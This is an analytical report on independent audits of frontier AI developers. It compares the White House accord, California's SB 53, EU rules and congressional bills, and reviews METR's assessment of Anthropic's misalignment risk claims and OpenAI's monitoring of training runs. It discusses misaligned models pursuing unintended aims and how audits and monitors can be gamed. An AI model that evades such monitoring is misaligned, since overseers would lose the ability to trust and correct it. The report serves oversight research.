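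The PCAOB is changing how it works. In June 2026 its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to overhaul the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board would close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In November the board approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

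It is too early to tell how these changes will affect audits. Losing the outside expert may matter less than it seems, since the audit firms would have hired their own checkers, much as Gujarat's factories did. Closing the investor office is a greater concern because investors have a strong reason to want honest audits: they lose money when an audit is wrong.

### Ways to end the chain

Some alternatives to another layer of inspectors rely on chance, on evidence that outsiders can see, or on people who would lose money if the auditor were wrong.

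| Approach | Why it could work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random backchecks | The auditor can't tell which results someone will repeat | The regulator stops paying for them, or backcheckers start to collude with auditors |
| Liability | The auditor has to compensate people harmed by a false report | Victims can't prove the auditor was at fault, or the auditor can't afford to pay |
| Published evidence | Anyone can look for mistakes | The evidence contains secrets, or the auditor invented it |
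| Rival auditors | Each gains by exposing the others' mistakes | A few rivals agree to leave each other alone, or invent mistakes to win clients |
| Users who bear the loss | They want accurate results | Most of the harm falls on someone else |
| Accreditation | Only qualified auditors can do the work | A qualified auditor can still lie |

On its own, accreditation has the weakest record as a safeguard. Every auditor in the Gujarat experiment was certified, including those who reported false readings. Auditors can also game tests of competence. The SEC found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to training exams and that some had altered the pass mark, in a few cases passing with less than a quarter of the answers right.

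How well liability deters false reports depends on how much the auditor can lose. Suppose a false report earns an audit firm $100,000 and causes $10 million of damage, and victims who sue have a one in five chance of winning. A firm that could pay in full would face an expected loss of $2 million. A firm worth only $500,000 would face an expected loss of $100,000, the same as its gain. Compulsory insurance would help the victims, but it would deter the firm only if the insurer checked its work or charged more for careless auditing.

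Publishing the evidence lets outsiders spot patterns without visiting a factory. Anyone with Gujarat's audit reports could have seen that a suspicious number of readings fell just inside the limit. But honest factories might aim for that range to save money, and ruling this out required the backchecks. The state still wasn't publishing the reports when CAG examined them, though it said it would consider it.

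Rival auditors are most useful when they have nothing to gain from the result. The colleges that did Gujarat's backchecks had experience measuring pollution, but they audited a different class of plant and so weren't competing for the same clients. Paying rivals for every error they find would give them a stronger reason to look, but it would also tempt them to invent errors, which is why the rewards in Strulovici's chain grow.

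People who bear the loss have the best reason to want the truth, but they may be unable to act on it. Pollution harmed the farmers beside the canal in Gujarat, and their lawsuit created the audit system, but they still couldn't tell whether a reading was false. An insurer has more money and expertise, but it cares only about the harm it has to pay for. If its policy covers the first $100 million of damage, it has little financial reason to keep a disaster from growing beyond that.

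A regulator could backcheck an audit of a chatbot more cheaply than an audit of a factory, because repeating a request costs very little. Suppose an auditor reports that the chatbot refused 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the regulator repeats 200 of the 1,000, chosen at random. If the auditor had changed 20 failures into refusals, the chance that the regulator's sample would miss all of them would be about 1 per cent, but if it had changed only five, the chance would be 33 per cent.

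A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so a single mismatch would prove little. Several mismatches in the chatbot's favour would be a reason to repeat the other 800 requests. The auditor would also have to keep the original answers so that the regulator could check whether they were refusals. The regulator would need to get its copy of the model independently, in case the developer had given the auditor a stricter version.

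## How do today's AI audits measure up?

Six large American technology companies have promised to hire an outside auditor to review their AI safety work by 31 December 2026. Each will choose its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reforms there. European law already makes large online platforms pay for a yearly audit, and California makes AI developers publish accounts of their own safety work. A few evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation. These arrangements differ in who picks and pays the auditor, how often audits happen, how much error the auditor tolerates, what it can see, who reads its findings and who checks its work.

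### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up for its most capable models:

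- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

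The board committee lets an auditor reach the directors without going through the managers it criticises. But an auditor can assess a control without learning how well it works. For example, it could confirm that software for flagging dangerous requests to a chatbot ran every day and that staff read every alert, and still not know whether the software catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests or 20. To find out, the auditor would have to send the chatbot some dangerous requests itself.

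The accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open turning its measures into law.

The White House published deadlines on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. (They list SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in its place.)

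| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee to review compliance | End of January 2027 |

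The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. They might use that time to argue for stricter standards, but then they would be auditing against rules they had helped to write. Auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Hiring an auditor is also a metric that a company can meet without becoming any safer. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a team that retrains its models to look for hidden abilities, or by hiring a firm that only reads its policies.

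The federal government also reviews advanced models under a separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government had not published the framework and that smaller AI developers were unhappy about it. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the criteria stay secret, outsiders can't judge whether passing the review means anything.

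### California trusts developers first

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the approach of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies ways to verify developers' claims.

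The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model it releases. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

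SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how involved third-party evaluators were in its assessments, but it doesn't require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that none were involved. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly outside audit starting in 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The law does open several channels that don't depend on an auditor, including reports from staff and reports of incidents. Its weakness is that the developer writes the promises it has to keep. A developer that promises weekly tests and misses two weeks in a year has broken its framework, even though one that promises "regular" tests and runs only four has not. Developers that make specific promises therefore take on more legal risk than those that make vague ones, unless the state requires detail.

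Ziosi and the other authors write that California still has to decide how much detail to require, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. They want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. These choices will matter elsewhere because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent audit no more than a year before an employer uses the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark, so it in effect allows any result that the employer discloses.

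Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found 18. The law covers only tools that play a large part in a hiring decision, so outsiders could not tell whether the other employers had broken it or had decided that it didn't apply to them. An audit rule is much weaker when companies decide for themselves whether they need an audit.

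### Yearly audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most complete audit rules of the laws compared here, although it was written for platforms such as social networks and search engines. It applies to AI mainly through the software that recommends posts, ranks results and moderates content.

A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't sell it any for 12 months afterwards, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must change auditors after ten years in a row. It must also give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

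The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The auditor also sets its own materiality threshold, the size of error that would change its conclusion. This is better than having no threshold, but a platform that can choose its auditor may be able to pick one that tolerates larger errors.

A platform that receives an audit opinion other than "positive" has one month to adopt a report on how it will respond to the recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public versions, but must send the full versions to the regulators. These rules stop a platform from quietly ignoring a finding, though they don't force it to fix anything.

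The European Commission can also investigate a platform directly, so a platform can be fined even if its auditor approves. The system has no routine check on the auditors. Nobody repeats a random share of their tests or assigns auditors to platforms by lottery.

The EU's AI Act does less to ensure outside audits. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to using independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, unless their model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

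The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply. A developer that offers poor access and tight deadlines could fail to find a qualified evaluator willing to do the work. As a backstop, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. For most uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, the supplier checks its own compliance.

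### What Congress is considering

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

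The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes "Independent Evaluation" in the bill's full name. A June draft of a broader House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also had a part on independent verification. Transformer reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

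The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest in keeping developers from choosing their own auditors. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so a developer could no longer pick a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. But most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and a developer could release many models in that time.

The power to block a model could deter gaming more than a fine, because a developer might lose a year's revenue from its best product. But officials may hesitate to use such a severe penalty, as Becker suggested juries do. A smaller step, such as delaying a release until the developer passes a retest, would be easier to apply consistently.

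Some in the industry also want compulsory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and assessment by qualified third parties. Microsoft did not sign the White House accord.

### The arrangements side by side

The table compares the arrangements that exist or are backed by firm commitments. The last column covers the evaluation group METR's work at Anthropic, the most detailed recent case of an outsider reviewing a leading developer.

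| | White House accord | SB 53 | Digital Services Act | AI Act and its code | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The company | The company, if it uses one | The platform | The company, though the AI Office can send its own experts | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The company | No rule | The platform, with no fee tied to the result | No fixed rule | METR is a non-profit and has relied on donations |
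| Cadence | No date for finishing | A report with each new model, and risk summaries every three months | At least once a year | Around each model's release | Tied to Anthropic's risk reports, with continuing access |
| Tolerance | None set | None set | The auditor sets a threshold | The company sets its own risk limits | None set; METR describes its confidence in words |
| Channels and access | Not specified | Company reports, incident reports and whistleblowers | Data, premises and staff | External tests; the AI Office can demand access to a model | Access similar to an employee's |
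| Publication | Reports go to the board committee | The developer publishes its own documents, with redactions | Audit and response, with redactions | Summaries, where needed | METR publishes, with Anthropic's redactions |
| Checks on the auditor | None specified | None | The Commission can investigate the platform | The AI Office can run its own evaluation | Public criticism |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

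In every column, the developer picks the auditor. None of the arrangements uses random audit dates, although an auditor with continuing access can look at any time. None sets a numerical tolerance in advance, so once the auditor and developer have seen how large a discrepancy is, they can still argue about whether it matters.

The maximum fines differ greatly in how much gaming they can deter. By the *ReplayAudit* formula, a fine can deter gaming worth up to a ninth of the fine when the probability of detection is 10 per cent. At that probability, SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation would deter gaming worth up to about $111,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The Digital Services Act's maximum fine for a platform with a turnover of €100 billion is €6 billion, which would deter gaming worth up to about €667 million.

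Actual fines can be much smaller than the maximum. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, issued to the social network X in December 2025, was €120 million. At the same odds, a fine of that size would deter gaming worth up to about €13 million. Bad publicity and lost customers add to the company's loss, but only if the public learns what the auditor found.

### How much confidence can an audit provide?

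An auditor who ran a few tests and one who spent months with a company's records might both report finding no serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much they can rely on such a conclusion.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including its computers, security and how it makes decisions.

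| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Proposed starting point for all developers of advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
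| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and wider coverage of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer must report how often its chatbot refuses dangerous requests. An AAL-1 auditor might test the model the developer supplies and accept its word that the public gets the same one. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the deployment logs and interview the engineers. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish independently which models the developer runs, because a dishonest developer could have falsified the logs and coached the engineers.

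The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment missed many planted flaws, which suggests that ruling out deception is a very demanding standard. AAL-4 is better understood as a research goal than as a service a company could buy.

The levels would be useful for the accord, which doesn't specify a level for its audits. If each company had to state its audit's level, readers could tell a thorough audit from a quick one. But the label would become a metric too, so someone would have to check that an "AAL-2" audit met that level.

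*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes safeguards for the auditor's independence:

- auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit;
- standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor;
- people would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer, or the other way;
- researchers would urgently look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

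Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of confirming the company's, and would protect their criteria against gaming. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when any of them stopped being true. For example, a finding that relied on a particular filter would expire the day the company removed it, even if the next audit was months away.

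The proposal includes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that inspects financial auditors. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. KPMG's theft of the PCAOB's inspection lists shows that such a body also has to protect its inspection plans.

### Conditions for evaluators inside a company

After several chief executives called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter setting out what would make that credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

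1. Evaluators control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings.
2. Each company uses several evaluators with different expertise and lets them reveal where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board.
4. The company can't punish them for unwelcome findings, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
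5. They have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories want to turn conditions like these into enforceable standards. They point to AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for outside evaluations, and cite its early adoption by the evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio. An evaluator can refuse work that falls short of the standard, but the developer can then hire a less strict evaluator. AEF-1 would have more force if a regulator or large customer accepted only evaluations that met it.

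Anthropic has gone some way towards meeting the five conditions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. It agrees that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate.

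It is hard to see how Accenture meets the first condition. In December 2025, the company and Anthropic announced a multi-year business partnership that included plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture's evaluators may be honest, but their employer has another reason to want a good relationship with Anthropic. For the same reason, the Digital Services Act bars a firm from auditing a platform with which it has recently done related business.

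### What METR could and couldn't establish at Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed one of Anthropic's central safety claims. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right.

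METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. A pass-or-fail result would not have included these reasons and doubts.

Doubt about METR's methods limits how much its agreement with Anthropic should reassure anyone. If a reader initially saw a 20 per cent chance that the risk was higher than Anthropic claimed, and METR had an even chance of noticing if it was, METR's agreement would lower the reader's estimate only to 11 per cent.

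Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, but doing so made its monitoring look better than it was, and the public would not have known without an outside reader.

METR published a second assessment on 5 November, this time of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) used internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the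 acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the part of the assessment that matters most. The Evaluator Forum's letter accepts redactions that protect intellectual property, but only for a limited time. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning, much as a backcheck does, without making the evidence public.

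The November estimate also weakens the October one. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models couldn't yet do enough harm, and that will stop being true sooner if their abilities grow twice as fast. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats findings as valid only while their assumptions hold, so the October review would need to state a limit on the abilities it covered.

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's published criticism is evidence that it can. However, Anthropic invited METR, decided what the public could read, and could in principle end the arrangement. METR's independence has so far depended on its reputation and on Anthropic's willingness to be criticised.

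### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

A few recent cases suggest that today's AI audits sometimes measure up. When Rein and Kaufman, working for METR, began testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it was by then monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

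The connection is less clear at Anthropic. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of research acceleration, the company announced in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic wrote that it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so it may have reached that conclusion without METR.

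Where Anthropic made the statement may matter as much as when. American law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in such a filing, so the company had more to lose from an inaccurate account there than in a voluntary report.

These cases don't show how often companies respond. The companies had agreed to publication, and they may be more willing to publish findings they are ready to act on. Outsiders can't count the private reports that managers ignored. The Digital Services Act makes a platform answer each recommendation within a month, and a similar rule would create a record of how companies respond. For advanced AI, a regulator could also set a date by which the auditor must confirm each repair.

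### Secrecy, security, speed and cost

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about training and computing power. It proposes letting evaluators see the material and publish their reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a similar case for confidential access, and points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to break into their systems.

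Security is a more serious worry, because every evaluator with deep access is another person who could leak or steal something. How much evaluators add to the risk depends on how many people already have access. If 2,000 employees can see a developer's secrets and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 86 per cent. Fifty equally trustworthy evaluators would raise it to about 87 per cent. But an evaluator who also works for a competitor could do more damage than a typical employee, which is a reason for strict confidentiality rules and smaller teams.

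Auditors also struggle to keep up with how quickly developers change their systems. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If an audit takes three months and a developer releases a new model every two, each audit will describe an old model by the time it is finished. An evaluator already working inside the company could start before a release and test each change as it happens.

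The same speed makes it hard to write good rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early could lock in ineffective policies and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They favour laws that generate evidence first. The dilemma is a good reason not to fix every test in a statute, but a weaker reason to let developers choose their auditors, since the problem with letting an auditee choose is decades old and doesn't depend on how AI develops.

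Smaller developers have a different complaint, that audits take a larger share of their revenue. Much of the cost is the same whatever the developer's size, because the auditor has to build tests and learn how the systems work. A $3 million audit would take 0.03 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year, and 30 per cent of the revenue of one earning $10 million. Requiring the same audit of every developer could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

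SB 53 limits its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AAL-2 only for the leading developers. Both approaches make sense if the largest developers create most of the risk, but a small company with a very capable model could be missed. A regulator could instead set the level of audit by what a model can do and pay for small developers' audits with an industry-wide levy.

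### Auditors with something to sell

Some of the sharpest criticism of the White House accord comes from companies that sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which provides the accredited AI assurance services the article discusses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors. Such rules would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

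Both have a financial interest in compulsory standards, but the argument about undercutting is sound, as Gujarat's audit market showed.

The public can judge proposals for improving audits partly by whether they could hurt the firms that make them. Accreditation keeps out new competitors, so established firms have a reason to support it whether or not it improves audits. Unannounced repeats of an auditor's tests would expose every firm's mistakes, including those of the firms that proposed them. An audit firm that asks for accreditation but opposes repeat tests is probably protecting its business.

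Non-profit evaluators have interests too. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would do the audits it recommends. Some signatories of the Evaluator Forum's letter also run evaluation groups. These are among the few people who know how to do the work, so a regulator that ignored everyone with an interest would have hardly anyone to consult.

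The same few people also move between the organisations that write the rules, those that enforce them and those that have to follow them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives developers' incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A long waiting period between jobs would reduce these conflicts of interest, but it would keep scarce experts out of audit work while developers are hiring their first auditors.
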